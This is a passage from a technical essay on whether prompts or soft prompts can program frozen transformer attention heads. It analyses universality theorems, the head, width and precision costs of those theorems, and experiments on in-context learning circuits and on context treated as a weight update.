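| Target | −2 | 2 | −4 |

Choosing a different frozen head doesn't help, because each frozen head has only one $m$. The average contrast is $4m$, so matching a target with scores $x_ix_j$ requires $m=1$, and matching one with scores $-x_ix_j$ requires $m=-1$.

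The underlying problem is that a single head's score multiplies only two numbers from the input. If $w=1$ or $w=-1$ selects the target, the score should be $w\,x_ix_j$, which is a product of three.

Two heads with different attention can still produce the same output, so this does not yet rule out emulation. To compare the outputs, let $q$ be positive and large enough to outweigh the frozen head's fixed bias $b(w)$, and let the first content token grow without limit. The target head gives that token less and less weight, and the target's output stays bounded. The frozen head gives the token nearly all its attention, so the frozen head's output grows with the token. Extra tokens can't prevent this because their scores don't change as the content token grows.

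Restricting the content to a bounded range does not make exact emulation possible. Both outputs are ratios of sums of exponentials, and two such functions that agree on a whole range of contents agree everywhere. Even as an approximation, the frozen head has a large error in the simplest case. For the content $+1,-1,q$, the target outputs about $-0.57$ at $q=+1$ and $0.57$ at $q=-1$. With a constant appended, the frozen head's output is always larger at $q=+1$ than at $q=-1$, so at least one of the two outputs is wrong by 0.57 or more.

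### Where the missing multiplication can happen

A second layer supplies the third factor. In Hu and colleagues' module, the first layer approximates $w\,x_j$ and writes the result into token $j$. The second layer then multiplies $x_i$ by $w\,x_j$ to get the target's score. The first layer gets its product from the positional term $a_jx_i$, which failed to reverse the preference above. The term works here because the first layer only has to multiply the description by one content token, not compare two.

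Re-encoding performs the multiplication before the input reaches the head. Each $x$ becomes the pair $(x,-x)$, and the frozen head takes its query and value from the first number and its key from the second. The score is then $x_i\cdot(-x_j)$, as required. Replacing $x$ with $(x,x)$ instead makes the same head reproduce the original scores $x_ix_j$. One head is therefore enough for both targets, with no approximation error and no limit on the number of tokens.

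This is close to the smallest case of the universal transformer theorem. For one layer, one head and one-dimensional tokens, Liu and colleagues' construction turns $x$ into three numbers by multiplying it by the target's query weight, its key weight, and its combined value and output weight. The frozen head multiplies the first number of one token by the second number of another and averages the third. In the example the third number would equal the first, so a pair is enough. For a target with $2\times2$ matrices, the same construction uses six numbers per token, compared with the 29 that Hu and colleagues' input needs for a three-token sequence.

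The frozen head must have different query and key matrices. If the original one-dimensional head receives $cx$ instead of $x$, its score becomes $c^2x_ix_j$, which has the wrong sign for every nonzero $c$. More coordinates don't help if the query and key matrices are identical, because the score is then $x_ix_j$ times a sum of squares. Head A from the opening example is therefore one of the exceptions that "almost any weights" excludes, since both of its matrices are the identity.

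Although a prompt made entirely of extra tokens cannot reverse the preference in one head, it can do so in a suitable two-layer module by making the first layer re-encode the content tokens. A soft prompt like those in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* can make one head approximately apply a chosen function to each content token separately. If that function is $x\mapsto-x$ and a residual connection carries the original $x$ past the head, the next layer receives approximately $(x,-x)$ at every content position and can compute the target's scores. That layer must ignore the prompt positions, which a designer can arrange with a flag that the residual connection also carries.

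One layer can also do it with more heads. Suppose the layer has one head with scores $x_ix_j$ and another with scores $-x_ix_j$, and the prompt includes an extra token whose value is zero. The extra token has a separate coordinate for each head, which sets that head's score on the token very high or very low. Every content token needs a constant coordinate so that these scores don't depend on the query. A very high score makes the head's output nearly zero, because nearly all its attention goes to the extra token. The prompt can therefore select which head contributes to the layer's output.

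A longer menu of heads can approximate every target with bounded weights on bounded content, because a head's output changes continuously with its weights. But the number of heads is impractical, since a target with $2\times2$ matrices has 12 weights, and allowing ten settings for each would take $10^{12}$ heads. Like the transformers of Bai and colleagues that choose among $K$ penalty strengths, such a layer has all its options built in. The limit on prompt tuning that Wang and colleagues proved still applies, since they say it extends to layers with several heads. Their limit concerns exact fits to particular examples, whereas the menu approximates targets chosen in advance.

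A single head can also be enough if a frozen linear map first copies the whole sequence, including $w$, into every query and adds positions that hold fixed grid points. The algebra above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each token enters with only its own content and its appended coordinates. With the map in place, the head can look up the answer for the nearest combination of content and description. This works to any accuracy on bounded inputs, since the target's output is a continuous function of the two together. However, with three two-number tokens and 12 target weights, ten grid values per number would require $10^{18}$ stored answers. The head would also be looking up precomputed comparisons between content tokens instead of making those comparisons itself.

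### The single-head claim and the stated theorems

In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues describe their single-head result in several ways that are not equivalent. In the abstract, they extend the two-layer guarantee to a single head, and in an appendix they write that "a single frozen softmax head can mimic any task-specific head". In the list of contributions, they claim only that one head is enough for specific families of algorithms, such as a gradient step or linear and ridge regression.

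The modest claim is right for a gradient step, as counting factors shows. The template $f(w^\top x-y)\,x$ needs the product of the coefficients $w$ with one example $x$, and a single score can supply a product of two things from the input. The function $f$ is in the frozen linear map, and the final factor $x$ comes from the values. The stronger wording fails for a single frozen head that reads the paper's own input format, because arbitrary target heads need a prompt-controlled comparison between two content tokens, which the template does not need.

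The contributions list cites Theorem 3.2 for the single-head result, but that theorem is the $3n$-head variant of the two-layer construction. It states that the following sum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the target head's output:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3n}\mathrm{Attn}_s\circ\mathrm{Attn}_j\circ\mathrm{Linear}_j\begin{bmatrix}X\\ W_K^\top\\ W_Q^\top\\ W_V^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each of the $3n$ branches (60 for a 20-token sequence) passes the input through a linear map and then two attention layers. The printed formula seems to have its sum in the wrong place. It runs the last attention layer separately in each branch, although a branch recovers only one coordinate of the target's keys, queries or values. The proof sketch collects all the recovered coordinates and then applies a single final head. That order makes sense, but it still requires two softmax layers.

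A single-head theorem could rely on the enormous lookup table described above. Hu and colleagues cite earlier results in which a single head between linear maps approximates any continuous function. Applying such a result to the content and the target's weights together would give a single-head emulator of a kind, but Theorem 3.2 does not use this approach.

The conference abstract of Hu and colleagues limits the single head to the task-specific mode, which fits the mathematics better. The abstract of the later *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* does not mention the single-head case.

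It is less clear whether the second theorem puts the target's weights in tokens or in coordinates. According to an online summary of the conference paper by Hu and colleagues, the theorem uses extra tokens instead of extra dimensions. But in the August 2025 formula, the transposed matrices sit underneath $X$, which makes each content token longer without adding any tokens.

The paper's wording may have caused the confusion. Its proof sketch for the first theorem describes "appending special tokens" that encode the matrices, but the formula that follows appends rows. According to the limitations section, the prompt's length grows with the number of target weights, but the encoding runs along the embedding dimension. So in the first theorem, each token gets longer as the number of target weights grows. The second theorem also encodes its weights in token coordinates, unless it changed substantially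 before the conference.

### Whether this is still prompting

Hu and colleagues say that all adaptation happens "through the prompt alone". That description is defensible for appended coordinates, because the user's numbers remain intact and the added numbers are the same regardless of the content. If the module's input already has empty coordinates, appending $w$ is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to each token, much as many transformers add a position vector. Hu and colleagues also point to earlier methods that steer models by adding task vectors to token representations, though they acknowledge that putting context along the embedding dimension is non-standard.

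The comparison with a stored program holds in that the frozen module applies the description to the data. Whoever prepares the input only copies $w$, scales it by position and attaches it. The first layer then multiplies the content by the target's weights.

A prompt ordinarily goes next to the user's text and doesn't change the user's tokens, though, while appended coordinates lengthen every token's vector. So "the prompt alone" is accurate only if "prompt" means the entire input representation.

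Re-encoding is less clearly a form of reprogramming, because all the target-specific arithmetic happens before the tokens reach the frozen head, as with the pair $(x,-x)$.

Liu and colleagues speak of an input embedding rather than a prompt, and compare the method to model reprogramming, which adapts a pretrained model to a new domain by changing only its embedding layers. In their experiments, each token starts as a vector whose single 1 identifies its vocabulary entry, so the encoding is the table of vectors for the whole vocabulary, which a language model normally learns in training.

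## What the error bounds cost in length, width and precision

A theorem can guarantee that a suitable prompt exists but require more heads, prompt vectors or digits of precision than any computer can handle. The papers mostly state these requirements as formulas without numbers. Unless the text credits a paper, the worked figures below come from putting ordinary sizes into those formulas.

### Heads and temperature in the two-layer module

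The first layer of Hu and colleagues' module reads each coordinate of the target's keys, queries and values off a grid. The number of heads per coordinate is

$$H=\left\lceil\frac{2(b-a)}{(n-2)\,\varepsilon_0}\right\rceil ,$$

where the grid covers the range from $a$ to $b$, the content has $n$ tokens, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the allowed error in one coordinate. For values between −5 and 5, 20 tokens and an error of 0.01, the fraction is $20/(18\times0.01)=111.1$, which rounds up to 112 heads. A target with head dimension 64 has $3\times64=192$ coordinates per token, so the layer needs $192\times112=21{,}504$ heads to imitate one.

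Longer content reduces the number of heads needed because the positions also serve as grid points. With 2,002 tokens, one head per coordinate is enough, for a total of 192 heads, but the position code then adds 2,002 numbers to every token.

The factor of 2 in the formula makes the grid spacing about 0.005, which uses up half of the allowed error. The other half is for softmax weight that ends up on the wrong grid points. If the best score leads every other score by a gap $g$, a lemma in the paper gives the inverse temperature that leaves at most $\varepsilon$ of the weight elsewhere:

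$$\beta\ge\frac{\ln(n-1)+\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{g}.$$

For 20 tokens this gives:

| Gap between scores | $\beta$ for a softmax error of 0.01 | $\beta$ for a softmax error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 755 | 985 |
| 0.005 | 1,510 | 1,970 |

A tenfold smaller softmax error raises $\beta$ by only about 30 percent, while a tenfold smaller gap raises it tenfold.

The 112-head layer needs a larger $\beta$ than the table suggests. Its guaranteed gap is the grid spacing, $\Delta=10/2016\approx0.00496$. The stored values go up to 5, so the heads together may leak no more than 0.001 if the second half of the error is to stay below 0.005. If all 112 heads leaked the worst-case amount, $18e^{-\beta\Delta}$, $\beta$ would have to be about 2,930. This figure is cautious because a head whose range is far from the true product leaks much less.

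Such a large $\beta$ causes rounding problems in ordinary computer arithmetic. Each score contains a constant that cancels in the softmax, but the computer has to represent it first. When the true product is 0, this constant is $25\beta/\Delta$, or about 15 million, while the score gap between right and wrong grid points is only $\beta\Delta\approx14.5$. In float32, the standard 32-bit format, representable numbers near 15 million are 1 apart, which is fine enough to preserve the gap. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, they are 65,536 apart, so grid points as far as 0.2 from the product can round to the same score as the right one.

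A better layout would measure each head's grid points from the middle of that head's range, which would keep the largest terms below 300,000. Float32 handles numbers of that size easily, but neighboring bfloat16 values can still be 2,048 apart. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume an exact real-valued softmax and ignore numerical noise.

An error of 0.01 in each coordinate also does little to limit the error in the final output. With head dimension 64 and values up to 5, the second layer's scores could move by $64\times0.01\times11=7.04$, and $e^{7.04}$ is over 1,100, which makes the error bound useless. To guarantee an output error of at most 0.1 by the same chain of inequalities, $\varepsilon_0$ would have to be about $7\times10^{-7}$, which takes roughly 300 million heads.

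A sharper inequality reduces the number of heads needed. If no score changes by more than $\eta$, a softmax average of values between $-B$ and $B$ changes by at most $2B\tanh(\eta/2)$, however many tokens there are. For $B=5$ this allows $\eta=0.02$, and about 7.5 million heads are enough. This count still assumes that the errors in all 64 coordinates push a score in the same direction, so a typical target would probably need far fewer.

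### The width of the description

The target's three matrices contain $3dd_h$ numbers, where $d$ is the token dimension, and the module's input attaches two copies of them to every token:

| Size of target | Weights in the target | Numbers in an original token | Numbers added to each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=64$, $d_h=64$ | 12,288 | 64 | 24,576 |
| $d=4096$, $d_h=128$ | 1,572,864 | 4,096 | 3,145,728 |

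The second row gives the size of one head in LLaMA-7B. A 20-token input for a target of that size would contain 40 copies of the target's weights, about 63 million numbers.

The frozen matrices have to grow with the width of the tokens. The key matrix of a single first-layer head would have 4,097 rows and about 3.15 million columns. That is 12.9 billion entries, more than LLaMA-7B has parameters. Only about 8,200 of them are nonzero, so special-purpose software could avoid most of the storage and computation, but an ordinary dense layer could not.

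### Prompt length for approximating a function

When the weights are random, the main cost is the length of the prompt. At Hsu and Lai's rate of $m^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+d)}$ for $m$ prompt vectors, where $d$ is again the dimension of the input surface, setting the smoothness $\gamma$ to 1 gives:

| Dimension of the surface | Squared error falls as | Increase in length that halves it |
|---|---|---|
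| 2 | $m^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 10 | $m^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| 100 | $m^{-1/51}$ | about $2\times10^{15}$ times |

Halving the typical error, rather than its square, takes $4^6=4{,}096$ times as many vectors in ten dimensions.

These figures leave out a logarithmic factor, which is $(\log m)^{16}$ in ten dimensions. With it, the theorem's upper bound gets worse as the prompt gets longer, until $m$ reaches about $5\times10^{41}$ ($\ln m = 96$). The factor comes mainly from a general lemma about kernel estimators and probably overstates the real error. Hsu and Lai's experiments on an ordinary sphere, where $d=2$, agreed with the rate without the factor.

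The vectors also get longer in the geometric sense. A more accurate estimate uses a narrower kernel, which needs larger numbers in the prompt. For fixed, well-behaved weights, Hsu and Lai bound the norm of each vector by a multiple of $m^{2/(2\gamma+d)}$, so with $\gamma=1$ the norm bound doubles whenever the squared error halves. For random attention weights and a model of width $d_h$, the bound becomes

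$$\frac{m^{2/(2\gamma+d)}}{\sqrt{d_h}}+1,$$

again up to a constant. When the embedding and readout are random too, it is $m^{2/(2\gamma+d)}/d_h+\sqrt{d_h}$. Extra width therefore helps at first and then hurts, and in their experiments the largest norm did fall and then rise as the model got wider.

Part of the norm comes from the constant $c$ that suppresses the content token's attention to itself. For 10,000 prompt vectors on the sphere, Hsu and Lai's formula gives a bandwidth of 0.1 and a $c$ of 150, before any allowance for random weights. The exponential of 150 is too large for float32, but softmax code normally avoids the overflow by subtracting the largest score first, and Hsu and Lai computed their softmax in log-space.

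The problem is more serious in fully random models, where $c$ may have to grow in proportion to $d_h^{1.5}$, which is 4,096 at width 256 before any constant factor. Numbers just above 4,096 are 32 apart in bfloat16, but a difference of 1 between two scores changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 2.7. So the construction would need a more precise format, even though a suitable prompt exists in exact arithmetic. Nearly dependent rows in the equations for the prompt also make the prompt vectors very large.

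Petrov and colleagues prove comparable bounds for their specially designed head. These Jackson-type bounds cap the number of prefix vectors needed for a given accuracy.

Suppose the designer chooses the prefix's stored points in advance, and the target can be any function whose outputs differ by no more than its inputs do. If some input is more than 0.1 away from every stored point, two such functions can match at all the stored points and differ by 0.2 at that input. The prefix would store the same answers for both, so the head would be wrong by at least 0.1 on one of them. To keep the error below 0.1 on a sphere in nine dimensions, the smallest case in the theorem, the prefix needs at least 730 million points, because each point covers only 1.4 billionths of the sphere. Halving the distance to 0.05 multiplies this minimum by 256. Smoother functions can need fewer points, but *On the Universality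 of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* describes the scalability of prefixed models as unclear.

To compute a function of a whole sequence, Petrov and colleagues' network packs the sequence into a single number. A float32 number has 24 significant bits, enough for three tokens with two coordinates of 4 bits each. Twenty tokens with 64 coordinates of 8 bits each would need 10,240 bits.

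Using more of the transformer can shorten the prompt. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, where a transformer runs a neural network described in its prompt, the prompt length grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-p/(2s)}$ for error $\varepsilon$ and a function of $p$ variables with smoothness $s$. For $p=10$ and $s=1$, halving the error takes 32 times as many tokens, compared with 4,096 times as many for Hsu and Lai's prompts, though Hsu and Lai use a single attention layer and allow noise in the stored values.

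In another result from the same paper, the prompt length does not depend on the accuracy. With a special activation function in the transformer's first layer, $24d$ prompt tokens are enough to approximate any continuous function of $d$ variables. Because the number of coordinates is fixed, greater accuracy requires more digits in each coordinate instead of a longer prompt.

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on prompt size. For prompt tuning to memorise a set of examples on a single-layer transformer, the number of trainable parameters must be at least proportional to the number of examples. For LoRA, a proportional number is enough. Prompt tuning therefore cannot reduce the parameter count below LoRA's by more than a constant factor in this setting, and the theorem does not rule out that it needs many more parameters. Wang and colleagues' separate universality result depends on particular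 weights, and according to Hsu and Lai, so does a 2025 result on prompt tuning by Hu and colleagues.

### Exact simulation and the number of paths

Liu and colleagues' fixed transformer reproduces its targets exactly, so its cost does not depend on an error. It depends on how many routes information can take through the target's heads. For $H$ heads per layer, $L$ layers, head dimension $d$ and input dimension $d_{\text{in}}$, a sufficient width is

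$$\overline m=\frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d+H^L d_{\text{in}}\qquad(H>1).$$

With 2 heads, 3 layers, $d=28$ and $d_{\text{in}}=30$, the width is $4\times7\times28+8\times30=1{,}024$, as in Liu and colleagues' two-hop experiments. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, with head dimension 128 and token dimension 4,096. For an attention-only target of that shape, which has $32^{32}\approx1.5\times10^{48}$ paths, the formula gives a width of about $6\times10^{51}$.

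If each layer has only one head, the sufficient width grows only linearly with depth. It is $(L+1)\max(2d,d_{\text{in}})$, which is 135,168 for 32 layers of the same dimensions.

Residual connections act as one more head, so the small example with 2 heads and 3 layers needs a width of 2,994 instead of 1,024. Gated feed-forward layers increase the required width far more. If each has $r$ neurons, the width grows as $(2Hr)^L(d_{\text{in}}+d)$, which is about 6 billion for the small example with $r=120$, ignoring a constant factor.

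Part of this growth is unavoidable for Liu and colleagues' method. They prove that the width must be at least $H^{L/2}$, even for one-dimensional inputs. For 32 layers of 32 heads, this is $32^{16}\approx1.2\times10^{24}$, which is far below the sufficient width but still impractical. The lower bound applies only to attention matching, in which the frozen model must reproduce every attention matrix of the target. Liu and colleagues prove it by assuming that the frozen model already has those matrices and showing that a narrower model still cannot combine the paths.

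This bound may not apply to a transformer that simulates its target another way. Liu and colleagues mention one possibility, a transformer that simulates a Turing machine running the target's code, but its size is not guaranteed to be reasonable. They leave lower bounds for more general forms of simulation as an open problem.

Solving one task can also take much less width than simulating every target. Their sparse model with residual connections, normalisation and frozen random feed-forward layers solved the two-hop task perfectly at a width of 1,024.

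Finite precision does little harm to the sparse construction. Its frozen entries are all 0 or 1, which a computer stores exactly, and Liu and colleagues argue that its numerical error is essentially the same as that of running the target itself at the same precision. They note that with random weights, the condition number of the linear system for the embedding determines how much rounding errors can grow. At a condition number of a million, a float32 result can lose six of its roughly seven decimal digits of accuracy.

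### How much a text prompt can carry

Most of these constructions allow arbitrary vectors in the prompt, but a person typing a prompt can only choose tokens. A prompt of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ carries at most $N\log_2V$ bits. For LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the limit is just under 15 bits per token.

A head with $3dd_h$ weights stored at $q$ bits each has $3dd_hq$ bits. A prompt that could specify any setting of these weights would need at least

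$$N\ge\frac{3dd_h\,q}{\log_2V}$$

tokens:

| Size of head | Bits per weight | Bits in the head | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=64$, $d_h=64$ | 4 | 49,152 | about 3,300 |
| $d=4096$, $d_h=128$ | 4 | 6.3 million | about 420,000 |
| $d=4096$, $d_h=128$ | 16 | 25.2 million | about 1.7 million |

Soft prompts can hold much more information. One vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each carries up to 65,536 bits, so 96 vectors could hold the 4-bit head in the second row. This calculation doesn't show whether a frozen model can use those bits.

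The table overstates the number of different functions, because many settings of the weights compute the same one. The scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so multiplying $W_K$ by an invertible matrix $G$ and $W_Q$ by the inverse of its transpose leaves the head's behavior unchanged. For real-valued weights, this removes $d_h^2$ degrees of freedom, which is a third of the total for the smaller head and about 1 percent for the larger one. Rounding the weights complicates the count, since most choices of $G$ turn rounded weights into unrounded ones.

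Allowing some error makes a bigger difference to the required length, because many heads with different weights give nearly the same outputs on the contents that matter, and a prompt does not have to distinguish between them. The length also depends on the number of targets. Choosing among 1,000 algorithms takes 10 bits, which fit in a single token if the frozen model already contains all of them.

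## What trained attention does when only the prompt changes

The universality proofs show that programmable modules exist, but mostly with weights chosen for the purpose. The claim that training produces such weights is separate and empirical. A weaker claim is that a prompt selects among skills the network learned in training. Experiments that seem to support the stronger claim often support only the weaker one.

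### Small modules trained and then frozen

In one experiment in the August 2025 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues trained a single head with linear maps to compute $\tanh(w^\top x-y)\,x$. After 19 epochs, the mean squared error on test data was 0.0003. Since tanh stayed the same throughout, this result shows that gradient descent can find a layer for one template, as the task-specific mode requires.

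A second experiment followed the two-layer construction. Separate multi-head models learned to produce a target head's keys, queries and values, and a single-head layer then combined them. The mean squared errors, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Heads | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 3.469 | 2.802 | 1.222 | 1.012 | 0.793 | 0.686 |
| Heads × error | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

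Hu and colleagues describe this trend as $O(1/H)$ for $H$ heads. If the error fell as $1/H$, the last row would stay constant, but it more than doubles. From 1 to 12 heads, the error falls roughly as $H^{-0.65}$. The construction should do much better because its grid spacing shrinks as $1/H$, so its squared error should shrink as $1/H^2$ once the grid is fine enough. Twelve heads would then have 1/144 of the error of one head, but the trained twelve-head model had about a fifth. These results give little sign that training found the grid.

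It is also unclear from the description of this experiment whether the target's weights changed from one sample to the next. If they didn't, the models learned to copy a single head, and the prompt did not program them.

The third experiment comes closest to the claim in the paper's title. It uses linear regression, ridge regression and lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some of them to zero. Hu and colleagues trained one attention layer on a mixture of data from all three methods, froze it, and compared it with three layers that each specialised in one method. They then repeated the comparison on the Ames housing dataset, which has 2,930 observations. The mean squared errors were:

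| Data | Method | Specialised layer | Shared frozen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Lasso | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Synthetic | Ridge | 0.004 | 0.071 |
| Synthetic | Linear | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Ames housing | Lasso | 0.0354 | 0.0322 |
| Ames housing | Ridge | 0.0132 | 0.0252 |
| Ames housing | Linear | 0.0288 | 0.0250 |

The frozen layer did slightly better than the specialised ones on lasso and linear regression, so the paper's conclusion that it performs as well as they do is fair for those tasks. On ridge regression, however, its error was about 18 times as large on synthetic data and nearly twice as large on the housing data.

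The bigger problem is that every token in the prompt carried a copy of the coefficient vector $w$ next to the data. For the housing data, the researchers first fitted the three regressions and then put the resulting coefficients into the input. (They also mention an auxiliary network that approximates the coefficients, but don't explain how it relates to this procedure.) Once $w$ is known, all three methods predict with the same dot product, $w^\top x$. The methods differ in how they fit $w$, and that fitting had already happened outside the attention layer.

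The layer needed to learn only one operation, multiplying data by coefficients from the prompt. The first layer in the theoretical construction does the same thing, and training can find it. But the layer was trained and tested on the same three methods, so the experiment doesn't show that a frozen layer can run an algorithm it wasn't trained on.

### Demonstrations as a lookup table

Language models let us study attention heads that nobody trained to be programmable. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence after seeing up to twelve labelled examples. The labels were often invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints, so the models could not have memorised the pairing.

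About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.

The researchers separated these steps by copying internal activations between nearly identical prompts. When they exchanged the two labels in Qwen3-4B, the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 86 percent of the effect on the answer. When they instead replaced an example sentence with one of the other class, the keys in the same layers carried 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. (A change of one nat makes one label about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other.)

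This mechanism resembles two of the theoretical constructions. Earlier layers re-encode the label tokens, which changes how later heads with frozen weights attend to them, as in a two-layer module. Those heads then compare the new sentence with stored keys and return stored answers, much like the universal head of Petrov and colleagues. A prompt can therefore give the model a new table of labels. The experiments don't show that a prompt can also change how the words of the new sentence attend to each other, which emulating an arbitrary head would require.

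Adding examples does not give a single reader much more influence. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula to each reader's attention on twelve-example prompts and used it to predict attention on eighteen-example prompts. The formula overestimated the attention to matching labels for more than 90 percent of heads. One reader's total attention to matching labels rose only from 0.18 with six such labels to 0.19 with nine. The most selective readers in Qwen also kept a nearly constant share of their attention, 0.34 to 0.36, on the first position of the prompt. This position is the attention sink, where heads put attention they don't use elsewhere.

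If the scores were fixed, nine labels together would get 50 percent more attention relative to the sink than six. The total stayed almost level, so each label's score must have dropped by about 0.35 relative to the sink. The prefix formula allows this in deeper layers because the vectors there depend on the rest of the prompt. Gao and Gao describe these near-constant totals but cannot yet explain them.

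The models therefore need many heads to produce an answer. The prompt programs these heads, and each has a small effect. No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 nats. When the class flipped, the answer changed by 1.33 nats, and it took 14 heads to account for half of that change and 46 for 80 percent. In a group of twenty heads, amplifying three strong readers could not make up for removing the other seventeen.

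Until a label repeats, the readers put most of their attention on the sink and copy very little. A repeated label produces a signal that lowers the sink's score and frees attention for the labels. Qwen retrieved the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. The extra token in the small menu of heads described earlier works the same way.

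Some rules never worked, however many examples the prompt contained, including whether a word has an even or odd number of letters and what its third letter is. The models had no linear representation of these features at the end of the prompt. When the researchers wrote the missing class signal into the label tokens by hand, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 percent, so the lookup could work once it had that signal to match. In this setting, a prompt can attach new labels only to features that the model already computes.

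### What training has to reward

Gao and Gao also built the mechanism by hand in a three-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, which proves that the parts are sufficient. To test whether training would produce them, they trained four-layer transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each prompt used a new assignment of labels, so the network had to get the assignment from the examples.

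With the first two training mixtures, all six runs learned the lookup but none developed the switch. Examples were always reliable in this data, so ignoring them had no benefit. The researchers then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this version of the task, and all four developed a switch. Training can therefore produce a module that a prompt can program, at least when the programs are tables of labels and the table changes from prompt to prompt in the training data.

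Larger models also differ in how well they use a prompt. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the rule established by the whole prompt gave another. About a third of the models tended to copy the example. Further training on synthetic documents containing definitions of word endings, followed by questions about them, made models more likely to follow the rule.

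### Context as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the block's weights. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query token without the context, $a'$ the output with it, and $W$ the first matrix of the feed-forward network that comes next. Then

$$W a'=(W+\Delta W)\,a,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

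The update $\Delta W$ has rank one, and it is the smallest change that makes the two sides equal. For instance, if $W=(1,3)$ and the context moves the attention output from $(2,0)$ to $(2,1)$, the result rises from 2 to 5. Adding $\Delta W=(1.5,0)$ to the weights gives the same 5 without any context.

However, the update depends on the query. If the context moves another query's output from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$, the correct result is 7, but the first update gives 5.5. One fixed change to the weights therefore cannot generally replace a prompt exactly.

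For a single head, the prefix formula gives $a'-a=\alpha(b-a)$. The implicit update therefore describes the same bias as a change to the next layer's weights, and does not extend what a prompt can do. Such an update exists for any weights, including random ones, and also when recurrent layers replace attention. Dherin and colleagues checked the identity in a ten-layer transformer and found agreement to about $10^{-6}$, which confirms the algebra but does not show that the model had learned anything useful.

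Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates reduced the test loss at about the same rate as gradient steps on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. The model had already learned the skill that the prompt called for. The researchers also fitted one fixed update to as many as 100 queries for a single-layer regression transformer, and it approximated the context's effect on new queries increasingly well. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity but leaves models trained on language to later work.

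Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, provide such a test. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B sixteen examples of a simple mapping and compared prompting with several ways of putting the examples' effect into the model. One method adds a constant vector, measured from the shift that the examples cause at the last position of the prompt. The accuracies in percent were:

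| Method | Antonyms | Capitals | Past tense | English to French | Double a number | Add seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 93.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 83.9 |
| Rank-one update, trained | 90.7 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 98.8 | 86.3 |
| Constant vector | 85.5 | 89.5 | 86.3 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Rank-one update after Dherin and colleagues | 11.3 | 58.8 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

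The fixed update based on the formula did badly, but Skianis and Likas tuned only its layer and strength. A trained update of the same rank nearly matched prompting on average, so the rank was not the problem.

The constant vector recovered most of the benefit of the examples on the first three tasks, so on those tasks a prompt acts much like the single bias vector in the theory of Petrov and colleagues. On arithmetic it recovered almost nothing, although the same examples worked well in the prompt. A bias that doesn't depend on the query apparently isn't enough for every task, even when the model already has the skill.

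Prompting with examples was also more robust to a change in wording. When the researchers rephrased the test as a question and answer, prompting still scored 89 percent, while the trained rank-one update scored 48 percent.

### When evidence is enough

Genewein and colleagues compared prompts with weight updates on a task where the best prediction is known. They trained LSTMs and transformers with one attention layer to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction for the chance of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

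The first target was a single coin with a 20 percent chance of heads. A prompt made of flips works as evidence for such a coin, but a short prompt is weak evidence. The best six-flip prompt contains one head and gives a prediction of 0.25, while 20 heads in 100 flips would give 0.206. In the experiment, a soft prompt of six vectors was optimal for both kinds of network, but no six-flip prompt was.

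The second target was a coin with either a 20 or an 80 percent chance of heads, each equally likely. The training data covered both coins, yet no prompt or prefix the researchers tried was optimal, and lengthening the prefix from 6 to 25 vectors did not help. Full fine-tuning succeeded, as did LoRA on the transformer.

After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the 80 percent one, so the right prediction is 0.80, but the pretrained rule gives 0.92. A prompt of three heads and three tails lowers this to 0.78, but it also makes the prediction after a single head 0.56, when it should be 0.68. Adding more flips to the prompt can only concentrate the predictor's belief around one value, while matching this target requires a belief with two peaks.

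This limit on selecting among skills strictly applies only to hard prompts, because soft prompts could not have appeared in an ideal predictor's training data. Genewein and colleagues found soft prompts that made an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, although performance fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used to tune the prompts. Soft prompts had little effect on an untrained LSTM.

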